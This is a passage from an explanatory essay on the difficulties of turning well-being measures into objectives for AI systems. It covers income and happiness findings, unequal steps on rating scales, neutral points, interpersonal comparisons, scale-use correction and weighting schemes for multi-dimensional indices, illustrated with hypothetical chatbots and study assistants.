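A system that used the middle column's weights would put many times more weight on sparing someone a day alone than on a fourfold rise in income. With the ladder's weights, it would choose the income. Kahneman and Deaton caution that the gap may be exaggerated, because people reported being alone, having headaches and feeling happy for the same day. The gap still matters for Leo, because "alone" meant no social time with friends or family, even by phone or email. He would count as alone on most days, however long he talked to the chatbot.

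In Kahneman and Deaton's best-known result, ratings on the ladder kept rising with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling brought a similar gain, to well above $120,000 a year. Daily emotions stopped improving at about $75,000. They concluded that a high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found no such plateau. In his data from the phone prompts described above, average feelings rose with log income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. He and Kahneman then re-examined the data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They looked separately at happier and less happy people at each level of income, instead of averaging them together, and found a plateau only among roughly the least happy fifth. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope against log income dropped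 from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope barely changed (1.33 below and 1.21 above), and at the 85th it became steeper.

Killingsworth and colleagues say the yes-or-no questions hid this. At high incomes, people gave 89 per cent of the most positive answers possible, so the questions could barely distinguish contented people from delighted ones. They compare this to a dementia test on which most healthy people get full marks. Such a test measures how severe the dementia is, but would be a poor way to find out which of two healthy people is cleverer.

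So some of the apparent conflict between feelings and life ratings came from a coarse measure of feelings. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, supports this by linking national income to daily emotions as well as to life satisfaction when people can grade their emotions. But *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American time-use data that found no relation between income and daily happiness. Even in Killingsworth's data the relation is weak, with median happiness only about five points out of 100 higher at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

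People's choices can differ from both kinds of report. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave people pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. One pair was a job paying $80,000 with reasonable hours and about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and less sleep. The two answers usually matched. Considerations such as a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to explain the systematic exceptions.

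It would be hasty to have a system correct these exceptions as mistakes, because the respondents knowingly contradicted their own predictions in answers to adjacent questions. UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index* suggests that researchers may have misread what people want. A desire theorist would agree, and would say that someone who takes the demanding job for her family's sake is getting what matters to her, but a hedonist who trusted her prediction would say that she is making her life worse.

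The result of the comparison also depends on when people are asked. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Falk and Graeber (2020) randomly assigned some participants to give money to charity and others to receive money. The donors were happier at the end of the session but less happy four weeks later. A company that surveyed its users the same day would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that waited a month.

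### When the steps are not equal

Averages of ratings are meaningful only if the steps on the scale are equal, as the example of squared scores showed earlier. This assumption can plausibly fail. If two people both answer 6 and another two answer 4 and 7, the first pair has the higher average rating, 6 against 5.5. But suppose each step up the scale is twice as large as the step below it, so that a person who answers r has a satisfaction of 2 to the power r. Then the first pair have a satisfaction of 64 each, while the second pair have 16 and 128, which gives the second pair the higher average, 72.

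The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang generalised this problem in 2019. As Kaiser and Lepinteur summarise their argument, virtually any finding from ratings of this kind can be reversed by some order-preserving change of scale. Whether a reversal is possible depends on how the two pairs compare at each point on the scale. One member of the second pair answered 4 or lower and the other answered above 6, while both members of the first pair answered above 4 but no higher than 6. Stretching the top of the scale therefore favours the second pair, and stretching the bottom favours the first. Had the second pair answered 6 and 7, it would have done at least as well as the first at every point, and no order-preserving change could have put it behind.

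Bond and Lang's argument applies even in that case, because answers are coarse. Everyone in two groups could answer 6, even if everyone in one group was almost at 7 and everyone in the other was barely above 5. Researchers can't tell from the answers which group is more satisfied unless they make assumptions about these hidden differences and about the size of the steps on the scale.

### How uneven the steps would have to be

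Almost any result could be wrong, then, if people use the scale strangely enough. Kaiser and Lepinteur wanted to know how strangely they would have to use it. They defined a score, C, which is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when the whole scale lies in a single step:

C = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest standard deviation possible).

On a 0 to 10 scale, the ten steps add up to 10, and their largest possible standard deviation is 3. The doubling scale above is extreme, with a C of about 0.51. But the two pairs can reverse with a C of only about 0.06, if the step from 6 to 7 is stretched to 1.4, each of the two steps below it shrinks to 0.69, and the other seven stay equal to one another.

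Kaiser and Lepinteur used four methods to study how 1,268 UK adults actually use rating scales. In the first, they told half of the participants to treat all steps on a life-satisfaction scale as equal, and compared their answers with everyone else's. In the second and third, participants rated their own height and weight from 0 to 10 and later reported the actual measurements. In the fourth, participants used sliders to show how wide they thought each step was. The estimates of C ran from 0.105 to 0.151. The methods gave different results for which steps were wider, but none produced anything like a doubling scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore treat a C below 0.15 as plausible, and doubt that it exceeds 0.3.

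Even "plausible" leaves room for steps of very different sizes. If the five lower steps were each 1.45 and the five upper steps each 0.55, C would be 0.15, and one lower step would be worth more than two and a half upper steps.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran the regressions in 73 papers on well-being published in leading economics journals since 2010. Plausible ways of using the scale could reverse the direction of about a fifth of the 28,522 estimates. If the ratings gave only an order, as Bond and Lang feared, the share rose to about 60 per cent. Most of those estimates were for background variables that the papers did not report. Plausible scale use reversed almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers discussed. Kaiser and Lepinteur also checked for differences hidden within an answer by asking people where they stood within their chosen number. The finer answers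 gave nearly the same results, at least if the steps are equal. These findings are fairly reassuring for evaluators, who mostly need to know the direction of an effect.

Effect sizes held up much less well. Nine of the papers had estimates for both unemployment and household income. If the steps on the well-being scale are treated as equal, unemployment went with a drop in well-being of about 0.39 standard deviations, and a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income (about 2.7 times the income) went with a gain of 0.16. Making up for unemployment would therefore take about 2.4 units of log income, or roughly eleven times the income. Across plausible ways of using the scale, the average ratio could be anywhere from zero, where unemployment needs no compensation, to ten, where it would take some 22,000 times the income.

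An objective function still needs an exchange rate like this. Consider a careers assistant that aims to maximise its user's life satisfaction. Ben is out of work, and the only job on offer would leave his household with half its present income after childcare and travel. Halving income lowers log income by 0.69. If having a job is worth 2.4 units of log income, the assistant should tell him to take it, and if it is worth 0.5, it should tell him not to. Both values are within the plausible range. The assistant could have correct data on thousands of people like Ben and still give him the wrong advice, because its designers assumed that the steps on the satisfaction scale are equal.

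Medians avoid this problem because the middle person stays in the middle after any order-preserving change, but a median doesn't show how far everyone else moves. Gambles and time trade-offs also avoid it, because the trades people are willing to make determine the size of the steps. However, those steps also reflect how people feel about risk or the distant future.

### The neutral point

A measure that counts years of life also needs a neutral point, the score at which continuing to live is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing. The neutral point makes no difference when the length of life is fixed. If it is n, raising someone from 6 to 8 for a year gains (8 − n) − (6 − n) = 2, whatever n is. But an extra year of life at 6 gains 6 − n.

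The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by their effect on well-being, shows how much can depend on the neutral point. One programme raises 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year, which is worth 200 WELLBYs. Another gives 100 people an extra year of life at 6. If the neutral point is 0, the second programme is worth 600 WELLBYs and is better. If it is 5, the second is worth only 100, so the first is better. The two are equal when the neutral point is 4.

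Both 0 and 5 have problems as the neutral point. At 0, nobody can report a life that is bad for them overall, however much they suffer. At 5, the vast number of people around the world who report less than 5 would count as having lives worse than death. Asking people directly has not settled the question. In the institute's pilot survey of 128 people in the UK, respondents on average placed "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3, but the level at which they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. The life-extending programme is worth 470 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 1.3, and 70 if it is 5.3. In other small surveys, the point at which people would prefer not to exist was about 0.6, 2 and 2.5 out of 10.

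QALYs have a built-in neutral point, because death counts as 0 and health economists can give a state worse than death a negative value. A life-satisfaction scale doesn't have one, so whoever builds an objective out of WELLBYs has to choose it. Suppose a man rates his life at 4. If the neutral point is 1.3, each year of his life adds 2.7 to the total. If the neutral point is 5, each year subtracts 1, and a system that could not raise his rating would get a higher score if he died sooner.

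## Comparing one person's number with another's

The company with two study assistants added up its three users' ratings and got 20 for Design A and 19 for Design B. That sum gives a point from Ana, who rated her life 9 and 6 under the two designs, the same weight as a point from Chloe, who rated hers 4 and 5, but the ratings don't show whether those points are worth the same. Any total across people compares their gains, as does a single score learned from many people's pooled judgements, so the company can't avoid the question by leaving it out of the code.

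### Why choices leave the question open

Leo's choices between gambles gave his chatbot a utility of 0.6, on a scale where having nobody is 0 and having his friends back is 1. If we multiply all three numbers by 1,000, they describe the same choices, because he is still indifferent between the chatbot and a 60 per cent chance of getting his friends back. Now suppose the company can either bring Leo's friends back or raise the utility of another user, Maya, by 0.5. On the original scale Leo would gain 0.4, so a system that adds utilities would help Maya. On the new scale he would gain 400, so the system would help him instead, and neither person's choices can show which scale is right.

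Economists saw this problem in the nineteenth century. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes W. S. Jevons, who supposed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. He thought nobody could ever discover the difference if it held "in a like ratio in all directions". Someone who felt everything a thousand times as strongly would enjoy a loaf of bread more but also mind paying for it more, so they would buy the same bread.

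In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparing one person's well-being with another's has no place in economics as a science, because no observation can confirm the comparison. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists came to accept his position. Robbins liked to tell a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's principles, claiming to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin, but he could not see how to prove him wrong as one could on a question of fact.

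Robbins did not call comparisons of utility between people meaningless, though he is often remembered as having done so. Mises Wire points this out, even though it publishes economists who would ban such comparisons. Robbins described his own approach to politics as a provisional utilitarianism, which counts people as equally capable of satisfaction. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

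The obvious reply to the sceptics is that people compare one another's well-being all the time and often agree. A nurse decides which patient to see first, and a parent decides which child needs more attention that evening. Nobody seriously doubts that a broken leg is worse for one person than a paper cut is for another. In *Well-Being Measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021) turn this common sense into the principle that two people with the same history, meaning the same circumstances and preferences, are equally well off.

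The principle also covers gains. Suppose Stacey would gain more from a new job than from a new flat, and Thom's life would be exactly like hers whether both got a new flat or neither did. Then her gain from the job would be larger than his gain from the flat. Anyone who accepts comparisons of gains within one life must therefore accept some between lives. Jevons could object that Thom might feel everything a thousand times more strongly, but then their lives would not be exactly alike, because they would differ in something that determines well-being.

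The principle is a good answer to the claim that such comparisons are meaningless, but it doesn't let the company compare Ana with Chloe, who differ in both circumstances and tastes. Binmore remarks in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) that there are at least as many views on how to make the comparison as there are authors who write about it. Each of the main proposals adds an assumption that we can't test by observing people's choices.

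### Giving everyone the same range

A simple proposal is to set each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. A rating r then becomes

n = (r − worst) / (best − worst).

The assumption is that the distance from worst to best is the same for everybody. With only two designs to choose from, each user gives 1 to the design she prefers and 0 to the other, so adding the scores is the same as counting votes. Design B wins two to one, and the three-point fall in Ana's rating no longer affects the result.

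The result also depends on which other options are available. Suppose the company adds Design C, which is full of adverts and is the one all three users like least.

| User | A | B | C | A rescaled | B rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 20 | 19 | 8 | 2.58 | 2.25 |

Design A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and nobody wants C. A product manager could therefore reverse the decision by adding C to the list.

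If Leo is choosing between his friends and nobody, and another user between two colour schemes, both get a range of 1. The company could avoid this by using the best and worst lives possible for each person instead of the options on the list. It would then have to describe those lives, and assume that the best is equally good for everyone and the worst equally bad. Some people defend equal ranges as fair because they stop anyone from gaining influence by having stronger feelings. That is a reasonable argument about how much say people should have, but it doesn't show how much each person gains.

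### Imagining being someone else

John Harsanyi proposed comparing whole lives by imagining being each person. A judge asks whether she would rather be Leo, with his shyness, tastes and daily life, or Ana, with her own traits and daily life. Economists call the answers extended preferences, and Kenneth Arrow discussed similar judgements under the name "extended sympathy".

Gambles can turn these preferences into numbers, as they did for Leo alone, and put all three people on one scale. Suppose being Ana with Design A counts as 1 and being Leo with nobody counts as 0. If the judge is indifferent between being Chloe with Design B and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of being Ana and a 30 per cent chance of being Leo, then Chloe's position scores 0.7.

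Another judge might produce a different scale, though. Harsanyi thought that well-informed judges would agree, because people's preferences have causes, such as upbringing and biology, and a judge who took full account of those causes would know what anyone with that history would prefer. The philosopher John Broome objected that understanding what causes a preference is different from sharing it. A monk and a banker may each know exactly what shaped the other's preferences and still not want to be the other. If they are the judges and disagree about which life is better, the method gives two answers, and the company must choose which judge to follow.

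Judges also find it hard to set aside their own tastes. A sociable engineer who tries to imagine how Leo feels during his quiet evenings may instead imagine how bored she would be.

### Income that would be just as good

Marc Fleurbaey and his co-authors have developed a measure called equivalent income, which requires no judge or rating scale. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with a fixed reference level of everything else, would be exactly as good in her view as her present situation. If her income is y, her health is h, and the reference level of health is h*, her equivalent income is the y* that makes her indifferent between (y, h) and (y*, h*).

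Adler and Decancq place this in a family of methods that compare people by matching situations between which they are indifferent. These methods follow what Adler and Decancq call the Deference Principle, which requires that if a person prefers one situation to another, the preferred one gets the higher score. They defend the principle on grounds of autonomy, arguing that a planner who gives Philippe a lower score for a change he welcomes replaces his judgement about his life with her own. They allow some "laundering" of preferences beforehand, for example to remove those based on false information.

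The weakness is that the choice of reference can change who counts as better off. Suppose Priya and Tom each earn £40,000 and have moderate back pain, which Priya minds much more. She would give up £15,000 a year to be rid of it, and Tom would give up £5,000. If the pain became severe, she would need an income of £60,000 to be as well off as she is now, and he would need £45,000.

| Reference health | Priya's equivalent income | Tom's equivalent income |
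|---|---|---|
| No pain | £25,000 | £35,000 |
| Moderate pain | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Severe pain | £60,000 | £45,000 |

Priya is worse off than Tom by the top row and better off by the bottom row, although neither their lives nor their preferences have changed. Fleurbaey argues for good health as the reference, because two healthy people can compare incomes without asking how much each would pay for health. That is plausible for health, but the right reference for friendship or leisure is less clear. Equivalent income can also miss differences in feeling. If Priya and Tom had the same income, health and preferences, they would get the same number even if one was miserable, unless the designers had listed happiness among the things that matter.

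### How people answer in different countries

A company that already has ratings may prefer to keep them and find out how each person uses the scale. Scale use can vary between countries. In a 1995 study by Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson, Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than Canadian and American students did, and the Americans chose the extremes most often. These differences were small and did not overturn the comparisons between the groups' average answers.

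The language of a survey also affects how people answer it. Anne-Wil Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries found that people gave more extreme answers in their native language and more answers near the middle in English. A company that translated its survey could therefore see ratings change without any change in people's lives.

*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Fernanda Márquez-Padilla and Jorge Álvarez that countries' average well-being ratings are related to the pass marks in their schools. A person who grew up where 5 out of 10 was a pass may well interpret a 5 on a well-being scale differently from someone who needed a 7.

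Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and three colleagues introduced in 2004, are meant to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Every respondent rates the life of the same imaginary person. If one gives that life an 8 and another gives it a 6, the researchers attribute the gap to scale use and adjust the respondents' ratings of their own lives. Viola Angelini and colleagues applied this method in 2014 to people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. They found that differences in scale use explained a large part of the gaps in life satisfaction between countries, and that correcting for them changed the countries' ranking.

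The economist Angus Deaton doubted that respondents who read the same story are rating the same life. Some may feel more empathy for the person in the story, and others may fill in missing details from their own situation. A lonely respondent might assume that the person is lonely too, and his low rating of that person's life would then look like a habit of giving low numbers.

### Grey circles and calibration questions

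The question "How dark is this circle?" leaves much less to interpret. Benjamin and colleagues use the term "calibration question" for any question whose true answer should be the same for everyone. If two people see the same grey circle in the same way but rate it 60 and 75, the difference comes from how they use the scale or from error.

A survey run between June and December 2022 recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Of the 5,970 who finished, 3,358 passed strict quality checks and were kept in the sample. Each respondent rated 33 aspects of life over the past year on a slider from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions. Nine were visual questions about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of a region on an imaginary continent. The other nine were vignettes about fairly concrete matters, such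 as being able to remember things.

People's answers to these questions were roughly straight-line transformations of one another, so two numbers are enough to describe how someone uses the scale. Leaving out errors, a person's answer is

r = γ + α + β(w − γ).

Here w is the average answer the whole population would give about the same situation. The shifter, α, moves all of a person's answers up or down. The stretcher, β, spreads them out or squeezes them together around a central point, γ, which was about 60. An estimated 95 per cent of stretchers fall between 0.4 and 1.6. If the average person would rate a situation 80 and there is no shift, someone with a stretcher of 0.4 would rate it 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and someone with a stretcher of 1.6 would rate it 92.

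Using circles to correct life satisfaction only makes sense if people use the response scale similarly for both. There is some evidence that they do. Respondents who gave higher numbers to the visual questions also tended to give higher numbers about their lives, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. The higher correlation could mean that the vignettes capture scale use better, or that people were projecting their own lives into the stories, as Deaton feared.

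A follow-up survey gave 701 people 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. About three fifths of the differences in how people used the scales were consistent across topics, so a correction based on these general habits leaves roughly two fifths in place. Vignettes about life satisfaction itself could in principle remove the rest, but they bring back the problem of projection. People may also disagree about which of two lives is more satisfying, because they give different weights to work, family and health.

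Knowing someone's age, income or religion doesn't help much, because the demographic variables explained only 7 per cent of the variation in shifters and 14 per cent in stretchers. So the company could not correct Chloe's ratings by looking up the average for students like her.

Even a perfect correction would not answer Jevons. Calibration can show that a person uses numbers cautiously, because she will also rate grey circles cautiously, but it cannot identify someone who uses numbers like everyone else and feels everything more strongly. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call the corrected quantity "common-scale" well-being rather than true well-being, and say that using it to compare groups' welfare requires further ethical assumptions.

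### What the correction changed

The correction had its largest effect on measured inequality in well-being, which researchers often calculate as the variance of people's ratings. It reduced the variance by more than half for the four main questions, which covered life satisfaction, happiness, anxiety and whether the things one does are worthwhile. About four fifths of the reduction came from removing response error, such as careless or inconsistent answers, and only one fifth from adjusting for differences in how people use the scale. The size of the error is uncertain because Benjamin and colleagues had to assume that it was the same for questions about life as for the calibration questions.

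The correction barely changed the links between life satisfaction and circumstances such as income, marriage and unemployment, but it did change several of the links for freedom from anxiety. The results differed because demographic groups used the scale in much the same way near 70, the average for life satisfaction, but differently near 55, the average for freedom from anxiety. A company could therefore badly need the correction for one question and do without it for another in the same survey.

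Benjamin and colleagues tested the method on something they could check by asking people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and also to report it in feet and inches. On a standardised measure where 1 would be a perfect match, the relationship between the two answers rose after correction from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. This is encouraging, but the correction removes response error as well as differences in scale use, and the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

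Scale use can also change over time. When 2,472 respondents answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89 per cent of the variation in stretchers had persisted but only 55 per cent of the variation in shifters. Whole populations may also change how they use the scale over longer periods. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *A changing wellbeing scale?* (2026) describes work by Charlie Harrison and Alberto Prati on apparent changes in humanity's scale of well-being. If a product changes how its users answer, researchers can mistake that for a change in the users' lives, even in a randomised trial. For example, students whose assistant constantly praises them might start rating everything higher.

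### Doubts and a larger survey

The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, commissioned two evaluations of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being". In *Evaluation 1*, Kaiser (2025) praised a major methodological innovation in the paper but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. Caspar Kaiser is also one of the two economists who measured how uneven the steps on rating scales are. In *Evaluation 2*, Prati (2025) called the paper extraordinary.

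According to *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, The Unjournal's summary of the reviews, Prati's main worry was that the correction might not work well with only two or three calibration questions, which is all that most large surveys have room for. He suspects that the cost of extra questions is one reason why anchoring vignettes are still not widely used after twenty years. Two questions are enough in principle to identify a shifter and a stretcher, but the estimates may still be imprecise. The authors replied that they would consider how few questions are enough as they finished their revision.

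In *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Kaiser (2026) also asked whether the results hold in other cultures and in poorer countries, and whether they depend on the choice of calibration questions. The original sample cannot be used to test whether the results hold in other cultures, since everyone in it lived in the United States.

At a workshop in March 2026, the authors presented results from a revised version of the survey, with about 10,000 respondents from the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) reports that unemployment was still bad and income still good after correction, but the estimated monetary value of having a job changed by a factor of five. The correction had a particularly large effect on the estimated link between income and well-being. This makes the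 first survey's stable results for life satisfaction less reassuring, and it adds uncertainty to the exchange rate between employment and income, which uneven steps already make uncertain.

### Correcting Chloe's ratings

Suppose the company shows its three users some grey circles. The average person rates three of them 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and Chloe rates them 4, 5 and 6. She is using a third of the range around 5, so her stretcher is one third, and her corrected score is

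w = 5 + 3(r − 5).

Her ratings of 4 and 5 become 2 and 5. If Ana and Ben use the scale like the average person, their ratings stay the same.

| User | Design A, corrected | Design B, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 |
| Chloe | 2 | 5 |
| Sum | 18 | 19 |

The company should now choose Design B. Chloe's one-point gain was really a gain of three, and together with Ben's gain it outweighs Ana's loss.

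Only the stretchers matter for this choice, because the shifters cancel out when the company compares the totals. Design B comes out ahead whenever

1/β(Ben) + 1/β(Chloe) > 3/β(Ana).

If Ana and Ben both have a stretcher of 1, Design B wins only if Chloe's is below one half. On Benjamin and colleagues' estimates, roughly one person in twenty has a stretcher that low. Design B could also win if Chloe were average and Ana exaggerated. If Ana's stretcher were 1.6, her loss of three points would shrink to about 1.9, slightly less than the other two users' combined gains.

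Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individuals in this way because the estimates are too noisy. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical standard error of a person's stretcher was 0.27. If Chloe's estimate is 0.33, one standard error on either side gives a range of 0.06 to 0.60, and her corrected gain from Design B could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 16 points. At the lower end, Design A is still the better choice. Benjamin and colleagues recommend correcting averages and other statistics for large groups instead. That would help the company if it had thousands of users like Chloe, but not if it wanted to know what was best for these three.

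## Combining the parts of a life into one index

Chloe's single rating leaves the weighting to her. The company that makes the study assistant may want to see her health, studies and friendships separately, so it can tell if a design helps her learn but leaves her no time for friends. To get back to one number, the company has to choose which parts of life to measure, put each on a scale, give each a weight, and pick a formula to combine them.

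### Dimensions and scales

Benjamin and colleagues recommend a list that covers everything people care about, counts nothing twice, and includes only things that people can report accurately. The longer the list, the harder it is to avoid double counting. Happiness and freedom from stress both seem worth including, for instance, but a bad week will probably lower both. *Social network, fair payment, subjective well-being, and general health* adds each person's happiness rating to their life satisfaction rating, so anything that affects both ratings counts twice. The paper describes adding the two as common practice.

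Records can be ambiguous in a different way, because the company might not know whether a higher number is good or bad. Ruan and colleagues would combine survey answers with data such as sickness absence and the use of support services. They warn that a rise in either could mean people are doing worse, or that they now find it easier to get help.

The choice of units also affects the result. If the company measures friendship in hours a week and health from 0 to 10, a plain sum treats one hour with friends as equal to one point of health. If it measured friendship in minutes, friendship would count sixty times as much. Converting everything to a 0 to 10 scale doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide what earns a 10. An extra hour with friends adds half a point if a 10 takes 20 hours a week, but only a quarter of a point if it takes 40.

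### Two ways to take an average

Suppose the company settles on health, learning and friendships, and compares a demanding assistant with a gentle one. Chloe's scores would be as follows.

| Assistant | Health | Learning | Friendships | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.33 | 4.33 |
| Gentle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, so the demanding assistant gets (9 × 9 × 1)^(1/3) = 4.33. A different assistant scores highest under each formula.

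They differ because they permit different trade-offs. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean lets a point gained in learning make up for a point lost in friendship, however few friends Chloe has left. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes instead, so raising her friendships from 1 to 2 would make up for a fall in her health from 9 to 4.5. If she started at 6 on everything, raising her friendships to 7 would make up for a fall in health of only 0.86.

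If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero, and higher scores elsewhere cannot compensate. A life that scores 10, 10 and 0 gets the same result as one that scores 1, 1 and 0, so a system maximising the mean could not raise it by improving the first two scores until the third had risen.

The geometric mean also depends on where each scale has its zero, which is only a convention on most survey scales. A third assistant that would leave Chloe at 5, 5 and 4 has a geometric mean of 4.64, ahead of the demanding assistant's 4.33. Relabeling the 0 to 10 scale as 1 to 11 adds a point to every score and puts the demanding assistant ahead, with 5.85 against 5.65, although nothing about Chloe's life has changed. The arithmetic mean ranks the two in the same order on both scales.

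### Where weights come from

Experts could set the weights, but *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) points out that experts gave Britain's Office for National Statistics conflicting advice about which questions to ask, and that proposals of this kind include almost nothing about weights. People want a summary figure anyway, so they tend to choose weights without much justification. The "misery index", for example, adds the inflation rate to the unemployment rate, which treats one point of unemployment as being as bad as one point of inflation.

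Even with equal weights, how much each part of life counts depends on how the designers divide up the list. If the company splits health into physical and mental health and leaves learning and friendships undivided, health goes from a third of the index to half of it.

Researchers can also look for the weights that best predict how people rate their lives overall. *The value of health* fits answers about happiness and life satisfaction to the equation

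W = b₀ + b₁ log Y + b₂H + other characteristics,

where Y is household income and H is health. Dividing b₂ by b₁ gives an exchange rate between health and log income, like the earlier one for unemployment. *Analyzing the Effect of Factors on Individuals' Subjective Well-Being* relates overall well-being in Türkiye to people's satisfaction with their health, education, marriage, work and other parts of life. The link with health was about equally strong for people with low and high well-being, which is some reassurance that one weight can serve for both.

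However, this approach is circular. If overall satisfaction is good enough to set the weights, the company could use it directly instead of building an index. The fitted weights will also miss anything that overall satisfaction misses, such as learning that is good for Chloe but brings her no pleasure. Mood may affect the weights too, since a cheerful person may rate both her life and everything in it highly.

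### Asking people what they would trade

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues wanted weights that came from people's own priorities. Their model is the way economists measure consumption. An index of consumption weights each good by its price, because someone who buys both bread and coffee will have adjusted her purchases until the last pound she spends on each is worth the same to her. Price ratios therefore show her exchange rates. Friendship has no price, so the researchers used a survey to estimate its equivalent, the amount by which a small improvement raises a person's utility. (Utility here means how strongly the person prefers an outcome.) If m₁ is that amount for the first aspect of life, then for small changes

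change in utility ≈ m₁ × (change in x₁) + m₂ × (change in x₂) + …

They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from major works in philosophy, psychology and economics, and recruited Americans online in December 2011. The main analysis covers 4,608 respondents. Each chose repeatedly between two options that differed in two, three, four or six aspects over the next four years but were otherwise the same. One option might rate "much higher" on health and the other "much higher" on freedom of choice. Respondents marked how strongly they preferred one option, and could not mark themselves indifferent. Because a computer varied the aspects at random, a regression could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. The American Economic Review published the final version in 2014.

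Among personal aspects, the well-being of the respondent and their family ranked first, followed by the family's happiness and the respondent's health. The table gives the estimated weights of some other aspects. A weight of 0.40 means that changing an aspect from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other shifted people's answers by 40 per cent of the preference scale.

| Aspect | Rank out of 108 | Weight |
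|---|---|---|
| Being a good person and living by one's values | 4 | 0.40 |
| Having a life that is meaningful and has value | 10 | 0.32 |
| Feeling that the things one does are worthwhile | 20 | 0.28 |
| Freedom from stress | 45 | 0.25 |
| Freedom from pain | 49 | 0.24 |
| Not feeling anxious | 92 | 0.13 |

The Office for National Statistics asks about both worthwhileness and anxiety. Respondents gave worthwhileness about twice the weight of anxiety in their choices, so an index that weighted the two equally would not match their priorities.

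Social status, power over others, relative income and fame after death had the lowest weights, near or below zero. People don't seem to behave as if these things matter so little, and Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have. They see some advantage in this, because preferences people endorse on reflection may be a better guide to their welfare than what they do on impulse. A company that used these weights would still have to accept differences between its index and the behavior recorded in its usage logs.

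The weights are also valid only for small changes. Suppose Chloe's real preferences follow the geometric mean, and she starts at 6, 6 and 6. She would trade small amounts one for one there, so the survey would give her equal weights and her index would be the arithmetic mean. If the demanding assistant then took her to 9, 9 and 1, the index would rise from 6 to 6.33, while the geometric mean, which reflects her real preferences, would fall from 6 to 4.33. As long as someone prefers balanced lives to lopsided ones, a fall in the index means that she is worse off, but a large rise may not mean that she is better off, and a system that maximises the index looks for large rises.

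### Whose priorities

The same people gave different weights when voting on national policy than when making a personal decision. Among the aspects in both kinds of question, freedom of choice rose from ninth place to first, and health fell from third to sixth. The two sets of weights were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.81, but the company would have to decide which set to use for its users.

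Benjamin and colleagues found some differences between demographic and political groups, though most of the main results held in all of them. Agreement between group averages can hide disagreement between individuals, and the researchers advise governments against pooling everyone's answers the way their study did. Suppose half the company's users give friendships a weight of 0.8 and learning 0.2, and the other half give the reverse. Both weights average 0.5. A design that raises friendship by two points and lowers learning by one then scores +0.5, so the company adopts it for everyone. By their own weights, the first half gain 1.4 and the second half lose 0.4.

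Differences between countries could be larger. All the respondents were in the United States, and the list of aspects came entirely from English-language sources. Ruan and colleagues cite the Global Flourishing Study, an international survey, as evidence that people in nearly every culture value the same broad areas of life. But people in two countries can agree that family and income both matter and still disagree about how much income a year away from family is worth. Data on how well people are doing in each area don't measure this trade-off either, because a country may score low on something its people care about a lot.

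### Grading a chatbot on seven dimensions

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests language models with 1,229 questions. The questions cover seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About seven in ten have a correct answer, and many come from standard exams. The rest ask for advice, and other language models, told to act as experts in each dimension, grade the replies against a checklist. A judge for relationships can also grade a reply about retirement savings if it mentions talking to one's family. Each dimension therefore has three scores: one for correct answers, one for advice on that dimension, and one for relevant replies to other questions. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of these three scores, and then the geometric mean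 across the seven dimensions, so that a high score in one dimension cannot hide a low score in another.

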